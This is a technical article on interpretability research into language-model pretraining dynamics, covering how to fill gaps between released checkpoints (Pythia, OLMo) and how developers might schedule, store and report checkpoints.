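Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations. The table is based on one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, sustaining 300 trillion operations per second, about a third of its peak. Small models often run less efficiently, so training them may take twice the GPU time calculated at this rate.

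| Rerun | Tokens | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M to step 10,000 | 21B | 19 |
| Pythia 1B to step 10,000 | 21B | 120 |
| OLMo 2 1B to step 2,000 | 4.2B | 35 |
| OLMo 2 1B to step 37,000 | 78B | 650 |
| Pythia 12B to step 3,000 | 6.3B | 410 |

At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, Dahiya and Blondin's rerun would cost about $60, and the same run with a 1B model would cost about $350. Training the 160M model with ten different seeds would cost less than one rerun as large as Ai2's. For models of this size, reproducing the training setup is probably a bigger obstacle than the computing time.

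### Carrying results to larger models

Most reruns with denser checkpoints will use small models, although researchers often want to learn about large ones. The evidence that small models are a good guide to larger ones is strongest for broad trends. Van der Wal and colleagues compared how linguistic information develops in models from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and the curves for different sizes had average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99.

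The exact training step at which a change occurs carries over less well between model sizes. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models learn the same tasks earlier on average. In Dahiya and Blondin's results, accuracy reaches its lowest point earlier in the 1B model than in the 160M model, but it is also below 50% at step 2,000 in the 6.9B and 12B models, at 32.3% and 42.0%. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so these figures can't establish whether the low point comes earlier or later as models get larger.

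The order of events has replicated best. In two GPT-2 models from Stanford, information about the repeated name was already harmful at step 1,500, when the head that later suppresses the name had almost no effect. That head differed between the two runs. In the first OLMo 1B, the same kind of information also changed from slightly harmful at step 1,000 to very useful at the end of training. But a test on subject-verb agreement in Pythia showed no such reversal, so the pattern doesn't extend to every task.

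Researchers can therefore use a small rerun to make a prediction about a large model, then test it on the large model's few checkpoints. If copying comes before suppression in a 160M model, a 12B model should show harmful copying but little suppression at step 1,000 or 2,000. If the prediction fails, or if the exact timing matters, rerunning the large model itself may be better. The stage ends so early that training Pythia 12B through its first 3,000 steps would take fewer GPU-hours than Ai2's rerun of a 1B model, although it would need many GPUs working together.

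## Filling gaps without training from the start

Researchers can often narrow a gap without a full rerun. They can measure checkpoints that a study skipped, which takes no training, or resume the original run from the last checkpoint before a change and train only across the gap. Where neither is possible, they can still look for clues in training logs, other model families and computed substitutes for the missing checkpoints.

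### Bisecting the released checkpoints

Baherwani and colleagues dated abilities in Pythia by bisection, which repeatedly halves the range between a checkpoint without the ability or structure and a later one with it. In Xu's study of OLMo 1B, the share of heads that are attention sinks passed one half somewhere between steps 56,000 and 126,000. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, that range has 70 intervals. Testing step 91,000 leaves 35 of them, and at most six more tests narrow the crossing to a single interval. Measuring every skipped checkpoint would take 69 tests.

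The last two readings, which come from neighbouring checkpoints, also show how steep the rise was at the crossing. The share rose by 63 percentage points over the 70 gaps, an average of 0.9 points per gap. A difference of 40 points between the last two readings would mean that most of the rise was sudden, while a difference of about one point would mean that it was gradual, at least around the halfway mark.

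A misreading near the threshold sends the search into the wrong half, where it ends right beside the misread checkpoint. Measuring two or three more checkpoints on either side of the search's result will usually reveal the mistake.

Bisection also assumes that the measure crosses the threshold only once. *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints* (Merrill, 2024) tracked how unevenly the size of the weights is distributed in the July 2024 OLMo 7B. The unevenness fell at first, then began to rise after 40,000 steps. If such a measure starts and ends on the same side of a threshold, the endpoints don't show that it crossed, so bisection has no interval to start from. A transient stage causes the same problem because it is absent at both ends.

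A researcher could catch any stage of at least 5,000 steps in Xu's gap by measuring every fifth checkpoint, 13 in all, and then bisecting wherever two neighbours differ. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) used uneven spacing instead. Preliminary tests on the April 2024 OLMo 7B had shown more change early on, so the study used checkpoints every 1,000 steps up to step 50,000 and every 5,000 steps from there to step 400,000. This required 121 checkpoints, compared with 401 at 1,000-step spacing throughout.

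### Resuming the original run

Once bisection reaches two neighbouring released checkpoints, only new training can narrow the gap further. Researchers can load the earlier checkpoint, continue training and save often. *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?* (2026) shows that pausing and resuming training changes nothing except possibly the order of the batches, provided that the weights, the optimizer's running averages and the position in the learning-rate schedule are all restored. To follow the original run, researchers therefore also need the original data order.

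Pythia 1B has everything needed to fill the gap between steps 512 and 1,000, where its first induction head probably formed. The 488 steps cover about a billion tokens and would take roughly 6 GPU-hours on the H100 assumed earlier for reruns. Saving every eight steps gives 61 checkpoints, including step 1,000. The rerun should resume partway through the learning-rate warm-up, which, as He and colleagues note, lasts until step 1,430. If the warm-up is linear, the rate should be 36% of its peak at step 512 and 70% at step 1,000. Starting a new warm-up from zero would probably delay the induction head, and jumping to the full rate could make it form earlier.

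Resuming saves little compute this early in training, since going from step 0 to step 1,000 would take only about 12 GPU-hours. The main benefit is that the resumed model starts with the original's partly trained heads, so a head in the new checkpoints is more likely to correspond to the same head in the released ones. Resuming saves much more compute late in training. For OLMo 2 7B, training through one 1,000-step gap near step 480,000, where Bayram saw the number of retrieval heads rise, would take about 160 GPU-hours, compared with almost 80,000 to get there from step 0.

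Few families are known to supply everything:

| Family | Optimizer state | Data order |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | for all 154 checkpoints | public |
| Other Pythia sizes | unconfirmed | public |
| PolyPythias | unconfirmed | public, one dataset per seed |
| OLMo 1 | public | public |
| OLMo 2 | unconfirmed for intermediate checkpoints | data files and training configurations public |

The entry for OLMo 1 comes from *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* by Chang, Park and colleagues (2024). They resumed training the 1B and 7B models at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, restoring the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule. They kept the original data but inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. In two of their three set-ups, they inserted each passage or a paraphrase of it ten times, 100 steps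 apart. After every training step, they measured the probability the model gave to the right answers to 1,800 fill-in questions.

The probability jumped after each exposure and then partly fell back, so the model learned a fact through many small gains. All ten exposures would fit between two released checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, and comparing those checkpoints would show only the net gain. Chang and colleagues also found that later checkpoints gained no more from an exposure than earlier ones, but the 7B model gained more than the 1B model.

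Other studies have used resumed runs to test the effects of particular data. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) added benchmark questions to the training data of resumed OLMo models and compared them with the original, uncontaminated run. The 7B model's accuracy rose by an average of 17 percentage points. After another 13% of the remaining training, the effect was no longer significant on two of the benchmarks. This comparison assumes that restarting has little effect of its own. A 17-point difference is large enough to make that assumption safe, but a one-point difference would not be.

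Bordt and Pawelczyk started several short runs from the OLMo 2 1B checkpoint at 210 billion tokens, each with about 1% of the data replaced. They wanted to know whether the ten experiments they planned to combine in one training run would interfere with each other, and found no sign that they would. The method can detect such effects, since training the model on the answers to one science benchmark raised its accuracy on a harder version by 6.2 points. They have released software for continuing to train OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models.

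Resuming training from a checkpoint with altered data shows what the model can learn from that point. It doesn't show what the original model learned next, but it can help find causes. For example, a researcher could resume Pythia 1B from step 512 twice, once with the original batches and once with repeated passages removed. If only the first run forms induction heads, repetition in those batches is necessary for the heads to form by the end of the run.

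If a developer releases only weights, the optimizer's running averages start empty when training resumes. The average of past gradients recovers quickly. At the common setting of 0.9, which Chang and colleagues report for OLMo, a gradient's contribution shrinks to $0.9^{50}$, or 0.5%, of its initial weight within 50 steps. The average of squared gradients can take much longer, since at a setting of 0.999 a contribution still has 37% of its initial weight after 1,000 steps. Researchers could approximately rebuild both averages by running the preceding batches through the model with the learning rate at zero, but they would need to test how well this works.

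### Why a resumed run drifts from the original

Even with every file available, the resumed run probably won't match the original exactly because of rounding differences like those in Ai2's rerun of OLMo 2 1B, especially if it uses a different number of GPUs or a newer software library. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that two pretraining runs with the same seed, code and settings ended up about as far from each other as from the released run they were meant to reproduce. Restarts can also introduce larger errors. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), a report on speech recognition, warns that a restart may restore the optimizer, the schedule or the position in the data differently, and treats every continuation as a separate experiment.

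Small models' training runs can be repeated exactly. In *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), short pretraining runs came out identical on two machines. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, ran continuations of a one-layer transformer twice and required every weight and optimizer value to match exactly. Comparing accuracy would not have been enough, because two runs with different weights can have the same rounded score.

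Drift is probably worst early in training, where many of the important gaps lie. Truong cites earlier work in which small changes to the weights had large effects early in training and much smaller ones later. In Truong's own experiments, a checkpoint's response to a brief change in training settings was highly repeatable after 500 steps but less repeatable over longer continuations. Resuming from the last released checkpoint before the change being studied is therefore better than resuming from a much earlier one.

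Comparing the resumed Pythia run with the next released checkpoint tests how well it matches the original. If it has the same induction heads at step 1,000, its intermediate checkpoints are probably a good guide to what happened between the released ones. If it has different heads, it can still show how such heads form, but not when the original ones did. Resuming two or three times would show how much rounding alone changes the step at which the heads form.

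### Looking for clues in training logs

A training log can help a researcher decide where to measure or resume training. Ai2 links to public logs for the 1B, 7B and 13B OLMo 2 runs. Such logs typically record the loss and the gradient norm (the overall size of the proposed weight change) at every step or every few steps, so they cover the time between checkpoints. A bump in the loss may mark a change inside the model, as it did when induction heads formed in Olsson and colleagues' models.

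A bump in the training loss may just reflect the text in the batches at that step. When Bordt and Pawelczyk retrained OLMo 2 1B on almost the same data in the same order, the small ups and downs of its training loss closely followed those of the original. A bump is better evidence of learning if it appears at a similar step in a run with a different data order, or in the loss on a fixed sample of text.

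Many abilities are too narrow to show up in the training loss log. If a new ability improves the prediction of one token in 10,000 by 3 nats, the average loss falls by only 0.0003 nats. Suppose the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 3 nats. The average over a Pythia batch of 2.1 million tokens would then vary by about 0.002 nats even if the tokens were independent, and it varies more in practice because tokens from the same document are correlated. A smooth log therefore doesn't rule out a change inside the model.

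A clear signal in the log isn't enough to determine its cause. After Ai2 had trouble with unstable training of the July 2024 OLMo 7B, Merrill examined the model's checkpoints for possible causes. Most weights and activations had shrunk, while a few had grown unusually large, especially in the early layers. Merrill suggests both changes as possible explanations, since either could make training unstable. Testing them would require training runs that prevent one or the other.

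### Combining model families

When no single model family covers the whole development of a structure, researchers can use one family to study its onset and another to study its later course. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied grammar this way in *Crosscoding Through Time*, using Pythia 1B for early changes and OLMo 1B for a longer run. In Pythia, accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion. In OLMo, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the model's activations kept changing up to 3 trillion tokens, ten times the length of Pythia's run.

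They also compared languages using checkpoints of BLOOM 1B, including one at 550 million tokens. That is earlier than the first checkpoint of most other model families, so BLOOM may be worth reconsidering for studies of early training, at least at this size.

The two halves do not form the training history of a single model. He et al. point out that OLMo 2 differs from Pythia in its data, architecture, tokenizer, optimizer and learning-rate schedule. Batch size also matters because it affects how many tokens a model needs to form induction heads. Any of these factors could explain a difference between the families, and two of them could cancel out and hide a difference.

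It is also unclear how to line up the training timelines of Pythia and OLMo 2 7B. The main reorganisation of the readout begins at step 512 in Pythia and, if the weaker result for OLMo 2 is real, at step 9,000 in OLMo 2. That is 18 times later in steps, 35 times later in tokens and 2.7 times later as a fraction of the run. The two models would therefore look similar when plotted against the fraction of training, but not when plotted against tokens.

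A comparison is safer if the researcher measures both families over the range they share. If a structure develops differently in Pythia and OLMo between 4 and 300 billion tokens, there is little reason to think Pythia's first 4 billion tokens show how it developed in OLMo over that earlier period. If it develops similarly, Pythia's order of events is a reasonable hypothesis for OLMo, but the timing may still differ, since induction came much later in OLMo 1 than in Pythia.

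### Interpolating weights

A researcher can also calculate a substitute for a missing checkpoint by blending the weights of two real ones:

$$\tilde\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_1+\alpha\,\theta_2$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the earlier and later weights, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 gives their average. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) created synthetic checkpoints this way because only a model's starting and final weights were available.

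The best evidence that interpolation can recover real states comes from He et al., who tested it on Pythia's readout at eight released checkpoints between steps 10,000 and 123,000. It worked well except for the two estimates affected by the faulty file at step 116,000 of Pythia 1B. However, the tests covered only one matrix and began long after the readout's main reorganisation, so they are not evidence that interpolation works for attention heads in the first few thousand steps.

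Other studies show only that blended models are useful. *Towards understanding evolution of science through language model series* (2024) averaged earlier and later models from a series trained on successive years of scientific text. On three tasks, the averages did about as well as the real model for 2014, but models that perform equally well can still work differently inside.

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used 15 interpolated checkpoints to estimate which mixture of data a model had been fine-tuned on. When a small trained network made the estimate, the lowest average error for BERT was 0.046 with interpolated checkpoints and 0.074 with real ones. For GPT-2, the errors were 0.104 and 0.121. If the interpolated checkpoints had closely matched the real ones, the errors should have been similar. The lower errors with interpolated checkpoints suggest that a straight path makes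 the effect of the data easier to detect, not that training followed a straight path.

Interpolation cannot show when a change happened within a gap, because it uses only the two endpoints. Suppose a circuit needs two heads, and its strength is the product of theirs. If each head's strength grows in proportion to the interpolation weight $\alpha$, the circuit's strength grows as $\alpha^2$ and reaches half its final value at $\alpha = 0.71$. Between steps 512 and 1,000 of Pythia, that corresponds to step 857. Interpolation would give this same answer whether the real circuit formed at step 520 or step 990. It would also miss any transient stage that left no trace in either endpoint.

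Interpolation between checkpoints can be tested on Pythia 160M, whose accuracy at choosing between two names is lower at step 2,000 than at steps 1,000 and 3,000. If averaging the weights from steps 1,000 and 3,000 doesn't reproduce this dip, interpolation fails to recover a known stage of training at this spacing.

Blending models from different families does not work either. *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022) tested this with two separately pretrained models of identical architecture, and the blended models failed at basic language modelling.

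### Following features with crosscoders

A crosscoder is a small network that describes the activations of several checkpoints with one shared list of features, such as "plural noun". Only a few features are active for any given token. If $a^{(t)}(x)$ is the activation for token $x$ at checkpoint $t$, then

$$f(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t W^{(t)}_{\text{enc}}\,a^{(t)}(x)+b\Big),\qquad \hat a^{(t)}(x)=W^{(t)}_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b^{(t)}$$

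The first equation combines the activations from all checkpoints into one set of feature values, and $\sigma$ sets the weak ones to zero. The second rebuilds each checkpoint's activations with its own decoder, $W^{(t)}_{\text{dec}}$. Each feature has one vector in each decoder, and its length indicates how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint. The vector can change direction during training while the feature keeps the same index, so the feature can still be tracked after a rotation that could break a probe.

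Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia 160M and 6.9B. Most features not present at initialisation began to form around step 1,000. In the 6.9B model, previous-token features appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and most induction features between steps 10,000 and 100,000. These features are directions in the activations of one middle layer, not attention heads, so their timing doesn't contradict the much earlier timing for induction heads.

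Fairly good evidence indicates that crosscoders describe the measured checkpoints correctly. Ge and colleagues trained separate linear probes for the same features at each checkpoint, and the probes' error tended to be lower where the crosscoder's vector was longer (average correlation of −0.87). The crosscoders also rebuilt the activations about as well as models trained on one checkpoint at a time.

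None of this recovers what happened between checkpoints. A crosscoder has no decoder for a step it wasn't trained on, so a curve of feature strength only connects the measured points. If a feature is absent at step 512 and present at step 1,000, we still know only that it formed somewhere between those steps. Adding checkpoints helps only if they exist, and Ge and colleagues note that the memory and computing required grow in proportion to their number.

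The choice of checkpoints can also distort summaries of the results. Ge and colleagues report that most features persist for more than 60% of the checkpoints, but 20 of their 32 checkpoints come before step 10,000. A feature that forms at step 14,000 and lasts until the end is present for 90% of training but at only 12 of the 32 checkpoints (38%). Measuring lifetimes in steps or tokens would avoid this.

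Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders on only two or three checkpoints at a time, chosen where accuracy or activations changed most. They then estimated how much each feature contributes to correct grammar at each checkpoint. For three checkpoints, a feature's scores are

$$r_t=\frac{|\mathrm{IE}_t|}{|\mathrm{IE}_1|+|\mathrm{IE}_2|+|\mathrm{IE}_3|}$$

where $\mathrm{IE}_t$ is the estimated effect of removing the feature at checkpoint $t$. One feature in Pythia 1B, which responds to "man", scored 0.52 at 1 billion tokens, 0.01 at 4 billion and 0.46 at the end of training. It seems to have lost its role in the task and regained it later. However, the last two of these checkpoints are probably steps 2,000 and 143,000, with 140 released checkpoints between them, so the feature could have recovered within a thousand steps or only near the end. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that their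 conclusions can depend on which checkpoints they select. They estimate that a three-checkpoint crosscoder for a 1B model takes about 12 hours on one A100 GPU, so repeating the analysis with a few checkpoints from inside the gap would be affordable.

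## Choosing a saving schedule and reporting its limits

Resumed runs and interpolated weights are substitutes for checkpoints that the developer could have kept. The number of checkpoints to keep depends on how precisely researchers should be able to tell when a change occurred during training.

### How many checkpoints a run needs

If each checkpoint comes at $r$ times the step of the one before, a schedule that starts at step $t_0$ reaches step $t_0 r^{n-1}$ with its $n$th checkpoint. Setting this equal to the last step $T$ and solving for $n$ gives

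$$n = 1+\frac{\ln(T/t_0)}{\ln r}$$

Spacing of 5% ($r$ = 1.05) from step 100 to step 143,000 takes 150 checkpoints. Pythia has 154 for a run of the same length, but leaves a factor of about two on either side of step 1,000. The two schedules put their checkpoints in different places:

| Steps | Pythia | 5% spacing from step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 99 | 8 | 0 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4 | 48 |
| 1,001 to 20,000 | 19 | 61 |
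| 20,001 to 143,000 | 123 | 41 |

Starting at step 1 instead of step 100 would add only about 50 checkpoints. Before step 20, a 5% gap is shorter than one step, so the schedule saves every step.

Linear spacing is better late in the run. The gaps in the 5% schedule exceed 1,000 steps from step 20,000 on and reach about 6,500 steps (14 billion tokens) near the end. A transient stage lasting 2,000 steps at that point has a roughly 70% chance of falling between checkpoints, while Pythia's grid would have two checkpoints within it. Evenly spaced late checkpoints are also useful to developers. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) reports that the next training stage of the 7B model started from an average of four checkpoints 4,000 steps apart.

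A developer can combine the two kinds of spacing by letting the gaps grow by 5% until they reach a fixed maximum. For a 7B model with 143,000 steps, the options compare as follows:

| Schedule | Checkpoints | Weights | Spacing near step 1,000 | Widest late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia's | 154 | 2.2 TB | factor of 2 | 1,000 steps |
| 5% from step 100 | 150 | 2.1 TB | 5% | 6,500 steps |
| 5%, at most 2,000 steps | 175 | 2.5 TB | 5% | 2,000 steps |
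| 5%, at most 1,000 steps | 233 | 3.3 TB | 5% | 1,000 steps |

The third schedule is a good default. It needs 14% more checkpoints than Pythia's and is far more precise in the period when induction heads form. Saving step 0 and the powers of two up to 64 adds another eight checkpoints.

Changes in the training data need their own checkpoints. The largest K2-Horizon model, with 375 billion parameters, switched to a new data mixture after 210,000 steps. At that point, a 5% schedule has gaps of about 10,500 steps, or 350 billion tokens. The developers also discarded the optimizer state at the switch and raised the learning rate again over 1,000 steps, so a 5% schedule could miss the entire rise. Nine checkpoints would cover the switch, with one just before it and eight after it, at 50, 100, 200 and so on up to 6,400 steps. The training loss averaged 0.88 just before the switch and 1.10 just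 after, but the two figures were measured on different text. Testing checkpoints from before and after the switch on the same text would separate a change in the model from the change in data.

### Schedules that projects use

BabyLM, a competition to train models on about as much text as a child encounters, requires intermediate checkpoints. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) requires one every million words up to 10 million, every 10 million up to 100 million, and every 100 million up to a billion. This makes 28 checkpoints, or 19 in the track that stops at 100 million words. The organisers want to measure how quickly models learn and compare their progress with children's. They count words instead of epochs (passes through the training data) because an epoch can mean different things in different entries.

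The round numbers make the rule easy to follow but reduce precision somewhat. Consecutive checkpoints differ by a factor of two just after 1, 10 and 100 million words, but by only 11% just before 10 million. If the same 28 checkpoints were spaced at a constant ratio, each gap would be about 29%.

*Pico* (Diehl Martinez, Africa and colleagues, 2025) provides software for training and analysing small models. By default it saves every 1,000 steps, or 2.1 billion tokens, which matches the spacing of Pythia's later checkpoints but leaves out the early ones. By the same rough correction as for OLMo, the default warm-up of 2,500 steps would delay induction heads to about step 1,400. They would then form between the first two saves, at steps 1,000 and 2,000, so researchers could date them only to within a factor of two. Anyone who uses Pico to study early training should shorten the save interval.

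*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) saves an untrained model, then closely spaced checkpoints, then widely spaced ones, by running one training configuration repeatedly with longer and longer intervals between saves. If its curves join points from separate runs, they need the same check as Ai2's two runs of OLMo 2 1B.

### What the checkpoints cost

At two bytes per parameter, a 7B checkpoint takes 14 GB, so 150 take 2.1 TB. The optimizer state and high-precision weights that Han and colleagues describe add 12 bytes per parameter, so a checkpoint that allows exact resumption takes 98 GB, and 150 take 14.7 TB. Keeping the full state for only every tenth checkpoint reduces the total to 3.4 TB. At 5% spacing, researchers could always resume from a point at least 60% of the way to the step they want to study.

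Hosting is cheap at this size. Hugging Face's *Storage limits* lists additional public storage at $12 per terabyte per month, available only with a paid plan. Free accounts have no guaranteed amount of public storage. At that price, the weights would cost about $25 a month and the full states $176. Training a 7B model on 300 billion tokens would cost roughly $35,000 at the GPU speed and price assumed earlier for reruns, so hosting the weights for a year would add less than 1%.

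Hugging Face (2026) also introduced storage buckets for files such as checkpoints and optimizer states. The buckets efficiently store content shared between files, but they keep no version history, so an overwritten file cannot be recovered. An ordinary repository is safer for checkpoints that a published study relies on.

Compression can reduce the space checkpoints take up because neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights. *ULPack* (Srinivasan Ashok, 2026) stores only the change in each weight, and uses the weight's previous size to predict how many bits the change will need. The method restores every weight exactly. On average, the compressed changes took 47% of the original space for Amber, 58% for OLMoE, 64% for Pythia and 71% for the first OLMo 7B. *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) used a simpler method and reached 38% for later Amber checkpoints.

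The earliest checkpoints take the least space to add. In Pythia 1.4B, the change from step 1 to step 2 took 0.5% of the space of a full checkpoint, the change from step 8 to step 16 took 22%, and the change from step 512 to step 1,000 took 72%. Later in training, closer spacing makes each change only slightly smaller. Halving the gap between BLOOM checkpoints from 10,000 to 5,000 steps reduced the compressed size from 57% to 53%, so saving twice as many checkpoints would take about 85% more space.

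Compression also makes checkpoints slower to open. To rebuild the fiftieth checkpoint in a series, a researcher must first decode all the changes before it. For a 7B model, decoding each change takes about six minutes on one processor core or half a minute on a GPU. Storing a full checkpoint now and then limits the wait. Compression would save around $10 a month in the 7B example, which hardly justifies the trouble, but the savings matter more for very large models. Srinivasan Ashok did not test the compression on optimizer states, which take up most of a resumable checkpoint.

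### What developers save and delete

Writing checkpoints takes time as well as space. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LayerCheck*, cite earlier work in which writing them took up to 12% of training time, and 43% in extreme cases. Faster compression can help. *Lossless Compression for LLM Tensor Incremental Snapshots* (2025) describes a method that would compress a 14 GB checkpoint in about five seconds on 16 cores. The time needed is a reason not to save more often, but it doesn't justify deleting checkpoints already written.

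The K2 Team wrote a checkpoint about every 250 steps so that it could return to an earlier state when training went wrong. It deleted older ones over time and usually kept one every 5,000 steps for evaluation. The 7B model trained for 1.1 million steps of 20 million tokens each, so the team saved about 4,400 checkpoints during pretraining. The public release has 70 across all training stages, so those from pretraining are more than 300 billion tokens apart on average. The first routine save came at about 5 billion tokens, but the first on the 5,000-step schedule came at 100 billion.

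The team could have preserved much more of the early training with a different deletion rule, such as keeping all 20 checkpoints up to step 5,000 and then one at every 5% increase in the step number. This would have left about 130 checkpoints, or 2.3 TB at 18 GB each, a modest addition to the 21.6 TB of training data in the K2-Horizon release. Checkpoints from before step 250 would have required a few extra saves.

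The developers' case for few checkpoints is much stronger for the largest models. One copy of the 375B model's weights takes 758 GB, and its 68 released checkpoints take up about four-fifths of the space used by all 380 K2-Horizon checkpoints. The denser rule would need only about 4 TB for the three smallest models together, about as much as five copies of the largest model's weights. The 3.7B, 7B and 32B models also share their training data and recipe, so researchers could study early training in the two smaller ones and test the results on the few checkpoints of the 32B model.

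Developers also have to check and label what they release. The K2-Horizon 7B run returned to an earlier checkpoint 43 times, once going back more than 22,000 steps. Checkpoints saved during a discarded stretch are not part of the final model's history, and publishing them without a label would mislead researchers. Checking and labeling take extra work, but that doesn't justify releasing nothing from early training. A few dozen early checkpoints of a small model would be enough for many studies.

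### Saving around a change

A developer might also save more often around the time a structure should form. For induction heads, the formula of Aoyama and colleagues gives an estimate, but in OLMo 1 induction passed Howe's threshold six to ten times later than the formula's onset. A window from half to ten times the estimate spans a factor of 20 and takes about 60 checkpoints at 5% spacing. This window is a stretch of the ordinary 5% schedule, so the formula helps little. Other structures have no such formula.

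Another option is to trigger each save with a signal from the run. Sun and colleagues do this to reduce the overhead of crash recovery during post-training. After every step, they divide the average change in a layer's weights by the average size of those weights, and add the result to a running total. They save the layer when its total passes a threshold, normally 0.001, or when 1,000 steps have passed since its last save. After a crash, they combine the latest saved copy of each layer. The training loss then stays within 0.54% of an uninterrupted run's.

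Such a combined checkpoint is unsuitable for studying circuits. If its previous-token head comes from step 600 and its induction head from step 800, the combined model never existed during training. A developer could apply the rule to the whole model instead, but total weight change may be only weakly related to the capability of interest.

General signals can fail to reveal important changes. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, trained small image models on synthetic pictures with known properties, and many of the models abruptly lost part of their ability to represent those properties. The training loss kept falling, and most of the other ten signals looked better for the declining models than for the rest. Kakati tried three standard alarm methods on every signal. The best combination of signal and method, chosen after the fact, raised an alarm within ten epochs of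 the onset in only 9 of 26 declines.

These were not language models, and a signal that tracks one capability should do better. Barez and colleagues recommend such measures because the overall loss can fall smoothly while single capabilities change abruptly. For induction, the best available candidate is Howe's combination of the previous-token score and a small copy advantage, though nobody has tested it as a trigger for saving checkpoints in a large run.

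Late alarms do less harm if the developer waits before deleting checkpoints. Suppose a run saves a checkpoint every 250 steps and keeps each one for at least 5,000 steps. If an alarm comes 4,000 steps after a change begins, the checkpoints from just before the change will still exist. The developer should also keep the regular schedule, because the statistical methods for interval-censored dates assume that the timing of checkpoints is unrelated to the event.

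### Logging measurements during training

Measurements take far less space than weights. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, one prefix-matching score per head comes to 1,024 numbers, or about 4 kilobytes. More than three million such sets of scores would fit in the space of one 7B checkpoint. Computing the scores on 100 sequences of 100 tokens after every training step would add about 0.2% to the computation for a batch of Pythia's size, not counting the work of extracting the attention weights.

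*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) shows what can be lost without such a log. It recorded the validation loss of an 8B model continuously, but measured interpretability only at checkpoints 50 billion tokens apart. One of the interpretability measures, the concept independence loss, stayed low for most of training and rose sharply in the final third. Checkpoints that far apart can't show whether the rise took a few hundred steps or tens of billions of tokens.

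More detailed records take more storage than summary scores. At each save, Pico can record activations and gradients from selected parts of the network, along with the batch of text that produced them. For its 570M model, these records take 2 GB per checkpoint, while the weights alone would take 1.1 GB at two bytes per parameter. Diehl Martinez and colleagues acknowledge that frequent recording can require significantly more storage and computation.

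A log contains only the measurements someone thought to make before the run, but researchers can test new ideas on saved weights years later. Using both works best, because frequent scores show when something changed and researchers can examine regular checkpoints to find out what changed. If a run can be repeated exactly, as with Truong's one-layer models, researchers can log scores in a first run and save weights at the interesting steps in a second. Choosing those steps by a fixed rule keeps researchers from picking the ones that suit a hypothesis. Truong set this kind of rule before the main runs began, selecting checkpoints by weight size and training loss.

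### A checklist for reporting

Authors can use this list before they publish, and reviewers can use it to judge a claim.

| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| All released and all measured checkpoints, in steps and tokens | Readers take a gap in the sample for a gap in the release, or compare step numbers across different batch sizes |
| Formation times as intervals | The first checkpoint with a structure passes for the moment it formed |
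| The same measurement at step 0 | A score that any untrained network would produce counts as learning |
| The threshold, and whether the authors chose it before seeing the results | The authors pick the cut-off that gives the neatest date or order |
| The numerical precision of the stored weights and of the measurement | Rounding produces undefined scores or false differences |
| The number of training runs and seeds | One run's timing passes for a general rule |
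| No claim about sharpness or order within a single gap | An effect of the spacing passes for a property of the model |

The first item is necessary even for a well-known suite. Pythia has 11 checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 13,000, but van der Wal and colleagues tested accuracy at only one of them, step 3,000. They state this clearly, so readers can tell that the accuracy curves give little information about that period.

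The maximum chance score can be an unstable threshold. Across the five checkpoints in Xu's chance analysis of Pythia 1B, the 99th percentile of the chance scores stayed between 1.45 and 2.08, but the maximum ranged from 7 to 768. With the maximum as the threshold, no head would have counted as an induction head at three of the five checkpoints, and the circuit would have seemed to vanish and return. Researchers who set a rule after looking at the data can still test it fairly by applying it unchanged to new runs. Kakati did this with a definition of the onset of a decline, and disclosed that it was set after inspecting most of the runs.

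A checkpoint may be stored in a different numerical format from the one used in training. Srinivasan Ashok notes that Pythia 1B was trained in bfloat16 but that its files use float16, another 16-bit format with a narrower range.

An example from Dahiya and Blondin shows why claims about the gap between checkpoints are risky. In Pythia 410M, the head that later suppresses the repeated name put 6% of its attention on that name's second occurrence at step 2,000, 72% at step 3,000 and 34% at the end of training. Someone who saw only the first and last readings would infer a moderate rise and miss the peak. For the 1B model, Dahiya and Blondin had only two readings, 1.4% and 53%, which they describe as a contrast between endpoints, not a trajectory.

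The following invented claim breaks most of the rules:

> Induction heads and attention sinks emerge suddenly and simultaneously at step 3,000.

Suppose the study behind it measured steps 0, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 of one run with 4.2 million tokens per step, and that the developer had released a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. A correct version would be:

In one training run, the highest prefix-matching score passed 0.5 between steps 1,000 and 3,000 (4.2 and 12.6 billion tokens), and the share of heads that are attention sinks passed 10% in the same interval. Both thresholds were fixed in advance, both measures were near zero at step 0, and all measurements used 32-bit precision. The released checkpoint at step 2,000 was not measured, so the order of the two changes and their sharpness are unknown.

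Measuring step 2,000 takes one more evaluation of the model and might settle the order, so a reviewer could reasonably ask for it.
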